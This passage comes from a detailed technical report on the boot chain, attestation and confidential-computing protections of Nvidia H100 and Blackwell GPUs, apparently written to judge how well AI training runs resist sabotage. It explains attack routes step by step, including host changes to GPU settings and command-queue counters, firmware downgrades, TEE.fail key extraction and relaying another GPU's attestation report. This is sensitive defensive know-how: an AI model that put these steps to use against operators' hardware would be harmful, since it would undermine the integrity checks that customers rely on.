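1. On boards that have one, an external root-of-trust chip starts first. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736, a small controller that sits beside the GPU. It checks the FSP's firmware and loads it.
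2. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the GSP's "first mutable code" (FMC), the first program in the GSP's start-up that Nvidia can replace after manufacture. The FSP verifies the FMC and starts it.
4. The FMC copies the main GSP firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, which on these GPUs handles protected data and commands from the host.

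A forum user asked why Nvidia added the external chip when the FSP can check its own firmware. The engineer replied that the external chip controls the board's flash memory and updates to it, so it makes sense for the same chip to read and check the contents. It can also report on itself and on the flash without going through the host's operating system.

The double check mainly helps against an attacker who rewrites the flash with a hardware programmer. That attacker would have to get altered FSP firmware past two separate chips, so a bug in one boot ROM should not be enough. But the FMC and the main GSP firmware come from the host's disk, and the external chip has no documented role in checking them, so an attacker who found a flaw in how the FSP verifies the FMC would face no second check.

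The external chip also runs firmware that Nvidia can update. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* release notes for the DGX H100 server list firmware versions for three such chips: one on the GPU tray, one for the server's management controller (BMC) and one for its BIOS. On an H100 board without an external chip, only the FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware.

### The driver's message

Step 3 depends on a single message, which the Linux kernel documentation calls the Chain of Trust message. The driver first polls a register until the FSP reports that it is ready. It then sends:

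- the address of the FMC image in the host's memory
- a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and an RSA signature
- the position and size of a region of GPU memory for the firmware's own data
- the address of the start-up settings for the GSP.

The driver copies the hash, key and signature from the file that contains the FMC. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP then makes its own copy of the image and verifies the signature. If the check succeeds, the FMC runs, and the FSP reports to the driver whether the boot worked.

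The FSP needs to check its own copy of the image because the original sits in ordinary host memory. If it checked the original and then fetched it again, a hostile administrator could swap the image in between. The FSP also has to calculate the hash from its own copy. If it relied on the hash in the message, the attacker could send the hash and signature of a genuine FMC with a different program.

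Hopper uses version 1 of the message format and Blackwell uses a slightly different version 2, with signatures of a different size, as Hubbard (2025) confirmed in *Re* while reviewing the driver code. The kernel documentation gives one RSA key size for both, so it may not be exact for each generation.

### Whose key the FSP trusts

The driver supplies the public key, and in most of the attacks described so far the attacker controls the driver. Checking a signature against a key the attacker chose would provide no protection.

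The altered four-byte image from the earlier toy example, whose hash is 7, shows why. The vendor's key pair uses remainders after division by 33. An attacker can make a new key pair that uses division by 85, with 43 as the private key and 3 as the public key. Raising 7 to the 43rd power and dividing by 85 leaves a remainder of 48, which becomes the signature. A device that accepted the attacker's key would cube 48 to get 110,592, divide by 85, get the expected remainder of 7 and run the image. A device that accepted only the vendor's key would divide by 33 instead, get 9 and reject the image.

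The FSP therefore has to check the supplied key against something the driver cannot change, such as a hash of the correct key burned into the chip, as Nvidia does with its BlueField processors.

Nvidia probably does something similar here, but the public descriptions of the message don't confirm it. The kernel documentation describes the FSP as checking the signature "against the provided public key and hash" but doesn't explain how the FSP decides to trust that key. Gu and colleagues describe the same check and don't explain this either. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. That would be false if the FSP accepted any key, so the statement implies a fixed key or a fixed hash of one.

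An H100 owner could test this by changing one byte of the FMC, signing it with a new key and sending both to the FSP. A refusal would show that the FSP rejects at least that unknown key, but not where the chip stores the correct one or whether a voltage glitch like Kate's could make the chip misread it.

### What disappeared with Booter

The Linux driver has separate start-up routines for the two designs and picks one according to the GPU's generation, as Hubbard, in *[PATCH v3 28/30] gpu*, explains. The main differences are:

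| Task | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the memory region for firmware data | The driver finds FWSEC in the VBIOS and runs it on the GSP | The driver sends the region's position and size to the FSP |
| Check the first program in the GSP's start-up | SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter | The FSP checks the FMC |
| Check the main GSP firmware | Booter, with a small bootloader | The FMC |

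The new chain removes Booter, the program in which Pry found an overflow. It also removes the driver's search through the VBIOS for FWSEC and the separate run of FWSEC that followed. An attacker probably cannot load and run the old Booter on an H100, because it was built for a Falcon, and the H100's FSP, GSP and SEC2 are all RISC-V processors, which use a different instruction set.

An overflow like the one Pry found could still occur in the new code, because signed programs take numbers from the host. Before starting the chain, the driver calculates the memory sizes the GSP firmware needs and writes them into a table. The FMC reads this table, reserves the memory and copies the firmware into it. A hostile driver can enter any sizes. If the FMC reserved a small area and then copied a large image into it, it would overwrite the memory beyond that area, much as Booter did. Careful code would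 reject such sizes, and no published account suggests that the FMC fails to.

Zhu and colleagues' method of writing code into a running processor should also fail on these GPUs because, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. They also name formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as part of the foundation for a root of trust. Such a proof can rule out overflows in the code it covers, but it usually assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly, which is not true during a voltage glitch.

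According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in loading the GSP firmware on either Hopper or Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that Blackwell can also start the GSP through SEC2, in a process like the FSP's. They tested only H100s, so they did not see it run. Perhaps only some Blackwell products use this route, or Nvidia has prepared it for later ones. If a Blackwell GPU accepts both routes, an attacker can choose the weaker one.

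### Settings that the host can change

Someone who controls the host may not need to alter any firmware, because the FSP also provides a way to read and change the GPU's configuration. Each setting, or "knob", has an active value that applies until the next boot and a persistent value that applies from then on. The GPU keeps the persistent value in a small store on the card. The knobs include confidential computing mode, the NVLink connections between GPUs, and ECC, which corrects errors in memory.

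If an administrator changes the persistent value for confidential mode from on to off, the active value stays on until the next boot. The GPU then starts without confidential mode, and all its firmware still passes the signature checks because it is genuine. Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile administrator can reconfigure the GPU in this way from the host or through the BMC. A customer who relies on confidential mode therefore has to check that it is on.

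Turning off ECC could do more harm to a training run, because flipped bits in the model's weights would go uncorrected. But the errors would be random, so an attacker could not use this alone to change a model in a chosen way. An operator could also find the affected GPU by comparing settings across the cluster.

It is unclear whether the FSP or SEC2 switches on confidential mode. It is the FSP according to a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, but SEC2 according to Nvidia's patents. Gu and colleagues see no security difference, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. The answer would still matter to someone looking for bugs, because the two processors run different firmware.

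Confidential mode makes some of the earlier attacks harder. Pry opened registers to the host and then finished the attack from an ordinary program. Gu and colleagues read all 4,194,304 locations in an H100's main register space, with the mode off and then on, to see what a host can reach.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
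| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The rest | 99.78% |

A hardware filter hides most registers when the mode is on. Nvidia does not publish what the remaining 1,042 locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them. The scan only read the registers, so it did not test whether a location that reads as zero would still accept a write.

In confidential mode, the GPU disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and limits the BMC to basic information about the card's health. A cluster that trains with confidential mode off still has signed boot but not these restrictions.

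Even with the mode on, the host can interfere with how the verified firmware receives its instructions. The driver encrypts its commands to the GSP and places them in a queue in shared memory. Gu and colleagues found that the counters marking the next command to read or write remain unencrypted. A hostile host could change these counters to repeat, reorder or drop commands, though it could not read or forge them. The researchers reported this to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the counters. They did not show that changing the counters lets an attacker control the result of a computation.

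### Returning to older firmware

NVIDIA distributes firmware for its eight-GPU HGX boards in numbered releases. The compatibility matrix quoted earlier lists downgrades from Hopper release 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". NVIDIA limits this note to customers who use Secure AI, its name for the confidential modes, and gives no reason for it.

One possible reason is a flaw in the older releases. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a VBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker "set an unsafe debug access level". It affects all Hopper releases up to and including 1.7.1, the same releases that customers have no supported way to return to. The match may be a coincidence, since neither notice mentions the other.

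Nvidia says this flaw would probably cause denial of service, meaning that the GPU stops working properly. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* gives it a moderate score of 4.2 out of 10 and lists Blackwell releases up to 1.2.0 as affected too. The score also includes a small effect on integrity, so an attacker might be able to alter something. The attack requires a local account with low privileges and is difficult to carry out.

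Nvidia's restriction applies from version 1.8.0. If an operator has not yet upgraded to that version, an attacker can exploit the older release's flaws without a rollback. Newer DGX H100 packages should be past 1.8.0, because Nvidia's *Version 25.10.1* contains the same GPU tray file that the later 25.12.2 release labels 1.8.1.

If hardware does block the downgrade, the external root-of-trust chip is a natural place for the check because it controls updates to the flash. The FSP could also refuse old firmware at boot by comparing the firmware's version with a value stored in a fuse. Only a check at boot would stop an attacker who writes an old image to the flash with a hardware programmer.

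The DGX H100 has a procedure for forcing a downgrade, which adds to the doubt, and NVIDIA's guide for the Blackwell-based DGX B200 also has a section on forcing one. An administrator may be able to cross the 1.8.0 boundary with a forced downgrade, or the hardware may block it.

The release number does not cover the FMC or the main GSP firmware, because both come with the driver. An attacker who installs an old driver gives the FSP an old FMC with a valid signature. The documented fields of the driver's message include a version for the message format but no minimum version for the FMC. Any minimum would have to be set by the signed image and the chip's fuses. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode should withstand, so Nvidia presumably enforces a minimum somewhere.

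### Nvidia's security notices

Most known flaws in Hopper and Blackwell server firmware are in the parts around the FSP. Two of the more serious ones affect the HGX Management Controller (HMC), a small computer that manages the GPU board. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that someone with administrator access to a Hopper server's BMC could gain the same access to the HMC and then run code or tamper with data. Nvidia fixed this in release 1.6.0. A flaw with almost the same description later appeared in the Blackwell-based GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, according to GCVE (2025).

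An attacker with administrator access to the host often has the BMC password already, so these flaws let that attacker hide code on one more computer, the HMC. The GPU would still check signatures on any firmware the HMC sent it. But security tools on the host are unlikely to inspect the HMC, so the attacker could use it to run code that changes GPU settings or restores an implant.

| Notice | Affected part | What the attacker needs | Listed effects |
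|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | HMC, Hopper | BMC administrator access | Code execution, data tampering and others |
| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU VBIOS, Hopper | A tenant's access to the GPU | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23301 | GPU VBIOS, Hopper and Blackwell | A local account | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23337 | HMC, GB200, GB300 and B300 | BMC administrator access | Code execution, data tampering and others |
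| CVE-2025-33242 | CX8 microcontroller, B300 | Not specified | Denial of service, data tampering |

CVE-2024-0141 is unusual because a cloud tenant could exploit it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), the tenant could write to a location Nvidia did not intend to expose and leave the GPU in a bad state. This could interrupt the next customer's work, but the notice mentions no way to steal data or install firmware.

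Several flaws involve debugging features. One is the VBIOS problem fixed after 1.7.1, and NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes the same kind of misconfiguration in the LS10, another component of these servers. GCVE (2026) classifies the B300 flaw under debug modes that override hardware locks. Engineers need such modes to test chips, but a mode left open can let an attacker access a protected register without forging a signature.

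The reported flaws closest to a root of trust are in the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with Nvidia's GB10 chip. The UAE Cyber Security Council rates one of them critical. That flaw, in a component called SROOT, lets a privileged user access protected areas of the chip and possibly run code there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) reports another flaw, an out-of-bounds write in the computer's system firmware. Neither notice mentions the FSP, and it is unclear whether the H100 or B200 shares any of the affected code.

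None of these notices describes a way past the FSP's signature check, but this is only weak evidence that the check is strong, because a flaw can stay hidden for years. Pry published the overflow in Booter five years after Nvidia released the mining card, although the card's owners had much to gain from such a flaw. H100 owners have less to gain from attacking the FSP because their GPUs already run at full speed. Anyone who found a flaw and planned to use it for sabotage would have good reason to keep it secret.

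## What an H100 attestation report proves

A customer who rents an H100 cannot watch it boot, but can request an attestation report signed with a key that only that GPU holds. A report that passes every check shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU recorded firmware and settings matching those Nvidia published for that version. It does not show that the firmware is free of bugs, and it does not cover the Linux driver that loaded part of the firmware.

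### The keys inside the chip

Nvidia burns a different device identity key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs reports with the private half.

Suppose the secret is 20, the firmware's hash is 4, and the chip adds them to get an attestation key of 24. If someone alters the firmware so that its hash becomes 7, the key becomes 27. Instead of adding, a real chip uses a function that nobody can reverse to find the secret. It is unclear which measurements go into the key, but the GPU derives it after checking the FMC, the first replaceable program in the GSP's start-up. A change to firmware that loads later may therefore leave the key unchanged.

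The customer has never seen this attestation key before, but a chain of five certificates gives them a reason to trust it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In this chain, the holder of each certificate signs the one above it.

| Certificate | What it identifies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's attestation key | The GPU |
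| Device identity | This GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signs identity certificates | The driver |
| Model | The Nvidia authority for the GPU model | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia itself | The driver, but the customer's software uses its own copy |

The local copy of the root certificate matters because a hostile driver could otherwise invent a root and sign a false certificate chain with it.

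It is unclear which processor holds the identity key. Nvidia's patents suggest that only SEC2 can read it, but the identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

### One verification, step by step

The program that checks a report is called a verifier. It can run inside the confidential VM that uses the GPU, or the VM can send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA's command-line tool supports both and lets customers apply their own rules to the result. A complete verification has six steps:

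1. The verifier chooses a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and requests a report through the driver. The GPU has to include the nonce in what it signs.
2. The verifier checks the signature on each certificate, up to its own copy of the root.
3. It asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
4. It checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the nonce.
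5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's reference manifest for each. The manifests have their own signatures and certificates, which it also checks.
6. It compares the report's measurements with the values that the manifests allow. The report has 64 records, each with a hash, its size and a field that specifies the kind of measurement.

Nvidia uses another nonce in step 3's revocation check to prevent an attacker from saving an old "good" answer and sending it again after a revocation. For the VBIOS manifest's certificates, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a separate result for whether the nonce in the answer matches the one in the request.

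A log in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* shows an H100 passing the certificate, revocation and nonce checks. The verifier read driver version 535.104.05 and VBIOS version 96.00.74.00.1a from the GPU. The verifier outputs a list of true-or-false results, including one called "measurements-match".

In confidential mode, the GPU does not run workloads until someone sets it to a "ready" state. According to NVIDIA, passing attestation does not set this state automatically, so the customer or the customer's management software has to set it. This step guards against running a workload on a GPU that nobody has set up, but it is weak evidence that somebody checked the report.

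### A report from a GPU with altered firmware

Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the GSP firmware and exploits a flaw in the FMC that lets the altered image run after the GPU has measured it. Without that flaw, the FMC would normally reject the image and the GPU would not start, so there would be no report to check.

The four-byte image from the earlier toy example can stand for the GSP firmware. Its hash was 4, and changing one byte made it 7. With three records instead of 64, the manifests and the report might contain these values:

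| Record | Manifest | Report |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS code | 9 | 9 |
| Fuse settings | 2 | 2 |
| GSP firmware | 4 | 7 |

The verifier's nonce is 5. To sign the report, the GPU hashes the nonce and the three records in the same way as the firmware image:

5×1 + 9×2 + 2×3 + 7×4 = 57, remainder 24 after division by 33.

With the toy private key of 7, the signature is 18. The verifier cubes it to get 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 24, so the signature is valid. The certificates are genuine, Nvidia has not revoked them, the nonce is right, and the manifests carry Nvidia's signature. Verification fails only at the last step, because the report contains 7 where the manifest allows 4.

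An attacker who controls the host could try to hide the mismatch:

- Changing the 7 in the report back to 4 makes the report's hash 12, but the signature still gives 24, so step 4 fails.
- Sending a report saved before the attack also fails at step 4, because it contains an old nonce.
- Changing the manifest to allow 7 breaks Nvidia's signature on the manifest, so step 5 fails.

The attacker would do better to take control earlier. Code that runs before the GSP firmware is loaded, and that controls how the GPU measures it, could record 4 regardless of what the image contained. All six steps would then succeed. The reliability of the report therefore depends on the code that makes the measurements.

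#### Mismatches without an attack

A failed comparison does not always mean tampering. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs could fail attestation with five driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and told customers to install 550.127.05 or later.

The episode suggests the check covers fuses as well as firmware. If someone burned new fuses on an H100, as Kate did on the mining card, the report might reveal it. But the company also suggested using the advisory to reassure security teams that such failures were not a breach. An operator who has seen many harmless mismatches may dismiss a real one, so it is worth checking which record differs before accepting a repair as the explanation.

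### The driver and the CPU

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user studying Hopper's confidential mode reported that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

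This is a serious gap because the driver negotiates the keys that protect all traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys while the GPU ran genuine firmware. To detect such a driver, the customer has to verify the software inside the VM, starting with an attestation report from the CPU.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how a security company combined the two kinds of attestation on Google's cloud. The machine had Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, and H100 GPUs. Intel's combined CPU and GPU check did not work there at the time, so the team linked the two reports itself:

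1. The customer's computer sent a nonce to a server program in the VM.
2. The program created a certificate for encrypted connections. It obtained a CPU report that contained the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The customer's computer checked the CPU report, then opened a connection and confirmed that the program was using the same certificate.
4. Over this connection, the program checked the GPU with NRAS and returned the signed verdict.
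5. The customer's computer checked the verdict and uploaded the workload over the same connection.

The hash in the CPU report ensures that the workload goes to the VM the customer checked. The link to the GPU is weaker because it depends on the program in the VM reporting the right GPU. Attackers can exploit this by relaying reports.

The attestation worked as intended, but CENSUS could not independently verify two pieces of firmware on the CPU side: the TDX module, which is the Intel code that isolates confidential VMs, and the firmware Google uses to start the VM. Both appear in the CPU report only as hashes, and to find out what a hash stands for, an outsider needs the source code and a way to build exactly the same file from it. CENSUS did this for the Intel component that signs CPU reports and got a matching hash. Intel provided no such build method for the TDX module, and Google did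 not publish the source of its firmware. A customer can therefore confirm that the cloud runs the expected files, but not what those files do.

CENSUS also pointed out that Intel holds the keys to sign a false CPU report that would pass every check, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. The team also found a bug in Intel's online verification service, which showed why customers should compare the service's verdict with the original report. By June 2026, Intel (2026) listed combined attestation of a confidential VM and its GPUs as available for the H100 and B200.

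### What the host can still see and change

Attestation happens before the work starts. Afterwards, data travels between the confidential VM and the GPU across a connection that the host controls. The GPU cannot read the VM's encrypted memory directly, so they exchange data through a staging area in ordinary memory, which the host can read and overwrite. To protect this traffic, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret at the start of the session and derive 44 keys from it. CENSUS independently counted the same number of keys in use.

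Gu and colleagues examined six routes that this traffic takes. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed through and looked at the staging area from the host. They also scanned the registers and found 1,042 locations that an H100 still exposes in confidential mode.

| Route | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Headers and queue counters, which the host can also change |
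| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | The size of a transfer, to some extent, from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted | Queue data for the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands, and completion signals that the host can change |
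| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown | Unknown |

The exposed command headers were easy to find. The driver keeps a table of the memory addresses it uses for commands, and the first entry is the table's own address. Memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes, so an attacker can look at the first number on each page. If the page at address 8,192 begins with the number 8,192, it is the table. From there, the attacker can find every command in the queue. The commands' contents stay secret, but a command's length can reveal its type.

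The timing leak is smaller. The team recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones without reading their contents.

For sabotage, the parts that the host can change matter more than those it can only read. Besides the queue counters described earlier, the host can change the completion signals, which might cause the driver to treat memory as wiped when the GPU had not wiped it. In the channel that sets up shared memory, the host could redirect the GPU to a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject the list because it lacks a valid signature. The researchers did not show that any of these weaknesses lets an attacker alter a model.

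The CUDA route is the most important for training because it carries the data and the model's weights. It is also the route outsiders know least about, because Nvidia does not publish the code. The researchers saw the CUDA software request the right kinds of keys, and they expect it to encrypt everything sensitive, but they could not confirm that it does.

### What a matching report leaves open

#### Bugs in genuine firmware

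A manifest contains the hashes of a particular version, even if that version has bugs. The verifier chooses the manifest based on the version the GPU reports, so if an attacker installs an old VBIOS with a known flaw, the verifier downloads the manifest for that version and the hashes match.

A customer can prevent this by refusing old versions, for example with a rule that accepts only the newest VBIOS. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate behind an old manifest, which would make the verifier's certificate check fail. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix refers to a "CERTHOLD" manifest status, which suggests that the company can also suspend a manifest. These measures don't help against a flaw that nobody has reported.

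#### Changes after boot

The GPU measures firmware at load time, so an attack that later takes control of the running program through an overflow doesn't change the measurement. Pry's attack worked this way. It changed only the data in Booter's memory and left the signed file exactly as Nvidia had made it.

NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, which should detect a GPU that has restarted with different firmware or with confidential mode off. Attestation is less likely to detect code an attacker has injected into memory, because the GPU does not hash all of its memory for each report.

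#### The vendor's honesty

Nvidia makes the chip, issues its identity certificate, writes the firmware, signs the manifests and runs the revocation service. A customer who uses NRAS also relies on Nvidia for the verdict. Malicious firmware with a valid signature would pass every step if a signed manifest listed its hash.

Running the verifier locally removes NRAS from this list, but the customer still needs Nvidia's manifests and certificates. Nvidia ships the GSP firmware as a binary, so outsiders cannot rebuild it from source and compare hashes, as CENSUS did with Intel's signing component. Customers could at least keep a copy of each manifest and compare copies with each other, which might expose an attempt by Nvidia to target one of them with special firmware.

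### Attestation outside confidential mode

Most training clusters run with confidential mode off, so it matters whether their GPUs can still produce a report. Nvidia's answer has changed. In the November 2024 forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a user asked which other GPUs supported attestation. The user was told that it was "effectively just Hopper", after a proof of concept on Ampere, and that Nvidia offered it only for confidential computing at the time.

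NVIDIA's instructions for version 1.0.0 of its attestation software, released in January 2026, required a GPU connected to a confidential VM. The instructions for version 1.1.1, released in February according to NVIDIA's archive, added "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", where CC stands for confidential computing. A library called Corelib makes this possible by requesting the report directly from the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA lists Blackwell as the only architecture Corelib supports.

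NVIDIA has also built attestation into Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors GPUs across data centres. A program on each server collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to NRAS daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

The forum and the newer pages differ mainly because they describe different times and different chips. An operator can now attest Blackwell GPUs in an ordinary training cluster, but no documented method clearly works for an H100 in ordinary mode. The February instructions also mention collecting reports through Nvidia's standard management library. They do not name the GPUs this covers, but the restriction in Fleet Intelligence suggests that Hopper is not among them.

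Even on Blackwell, a report offers less protection without confidential mode, because the host can still read and change the GPU's memory. The report can reveal altered firmware, but an attacker with administrator rights may not need to alter any. A daily check also leaves long gaps, and an attacker who knew the schedule could restart the GPU with genuine firmware shortly before each check. Checks at unpredictable times would be better. Nvidia describes the service's manifests as products of its VBIOS builds, so it is unclear whether the service also checks the GSP firmware that comes with the driver.

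### More than one GPU

Large models need many GPUs, but confidential mode on Hopper at first supported only one GPU per confidential VM. Gu and colleagues could use only one of the eight H100s in their server for their tests. A later release allowed several confidential VMs on the same server, each with its own GPU. That helps a cloud provider with many small customers, but not a training run that needs the GPUs to work together.

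Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential VM several H100s. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. An attacker who could tap or control those links might read or change the values that the GPUs exchange during training. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink traffic.

According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting a single Blackwell GPU works the same way as on Hopper. Each report covers only one GPU. An eight-GPU H100 server also has four NVSwitch chips, and NVIDIA's software collects separate evidence from those. A cluster of 1,000 such servers would therefore need 12,000 reports for its GPUs and NVSwitches. Network cards add more, because NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that newer ConnectX and BlueField models have their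 own attestation system. An operator who checks only the GPUs will miss altered firmware in the devices that connect them.

### The cost on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows down a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. But their comparison was careful, because they ran the same models from the same disks on the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

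| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Generating text on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Generating text on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit BF16 | 13% |
| Training the same model in an 8-bit format | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |

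The slowdown comes from communication rather than arithmetic. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a task, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. One text generator submitted about 185 tasks per step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of tasks once and submitting them together. In a test program, this reduced the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

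Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and made small transfers take about four times as long. In the 16-bit test, each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. At that rate, a 90-day run would take about 102 days.

Asad and Grunseid give 10 to 13 per cent as the general overhead of confidential mode in training, which leaves out the 24 per cent they measured with the 8-bit format. The 8-bit result may not be typical. Even with confidential mode off, the 8-bit run was slightly slower than the 16-bit one, although 8-bit arithmetic should be faster, so the software was probably not well tuned for it.

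Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs, because the data could leak secrets. Operators use this data to find out why a GPU is slow, so the mode may make some kinds of interference harder to diagnose.

The measurements cover a single server and do not include the time attestation takes. Large runs spread the work over many servers, whose network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocked this on the tested system, so data sent between servers would have to pass through the CPU and the slower encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect, which could be much larger than 13 per cent for a run that depends heavily on its network.

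## Extracted keys and relayed attestation reports

A customer can complete every step of a GPU verification and still send a training run to the wrong machine. As in CENSUS's procedure, the link to the right GPU depends on software that the customer can verify only through the CPU's attestation report. An attacker who steals the CPU's signing key can forge that report and pair it with a genuine report from another GPU. Firmware signing and secure boot do not prevent this, because the attacker has not altered any firmware.

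### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates code and data from the rest of a machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic. They built it for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

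The CPU encrypts what a confidential VM writes to memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore learn which ciphertext stands for which value without breaking the cipher.

This can expose a signing key. For each signature, the program picks a secret number k that it uses only once. To speed up the arithmetic, it splits k into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table in memory. Suppose the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the attacker knows that their ciphertexts are W, X, Y and Z. If the program uses X and then Z, the pieces are 1 and 3, or 01 and 11 in binary, so k is 0111, or 7.

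The private key d then follows from the signature. In ECDSA, the scheme that Intel's attestation uses, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message, then, apart from multiples of a fixed large number:

s × k = h + r × d

With s = 2, k = 7, h = 4 and r = 2, this becomes 14 = 4 + 2d, so the private key d is 5. Without k, the equation has two unknowns, so the signature does not reveal the key. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

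The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, and the interposer could monitor only one channel, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored module. They also forced the CPU to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the victim program's timing to match their recordings.

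They tested two kinds of server processor:

- On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports. The machines had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". With this key, the researchers could sign any TDX report they liked on any computer.
- On AMD's Zen 5 EPYC, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM, despite a new AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software. These keys belonged to the customer's workload. The researchers did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

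Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as platforms the research covers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. The post adds that the researchers' forged TDX report passed at the highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

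The researchers then attacked Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting any keys from a GPU. They presented an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX VMs. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran with no hardware protection.

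### How a relay works

Suppose an attacker controls two servers. Server A will run the customer's workload on a GPU with altered firmware or with confidential mode off. Server B has an H100 with genuine firmware and the right settings.

1. The customer connects to server A and sends a new nonce.
2. The attacker's software on A forwards the nonce to B.
3. B's GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs it.
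4. The attacker sends this report and B's certificates back to the customer, with a forged CPU report that describes A as a correctly configured confidential VM.
5. The customer checks both reports. The signatures, certificates, nonce and measurements are all correct.
6. The customer uploads the workload to A.

In the earlier toy example, the altered GPU was detectable because it reported a hash of 7 where the manifest allowed 4. Here the altered GPU reports nothing, and B's GPU correctly reports 4.

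The nonce does not stop a relay attack, because the relayed report is new. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which proposes a way to attest applications, distinguishes replay attacks, which use old evidence, from relay attacks, which use fresh evidence from another machine.

The attacker needs the stolen CPU key for step 4. Without the key, either the CPU report would show that A was running the attacker's software, or A could not produce a valid CPU report at all.

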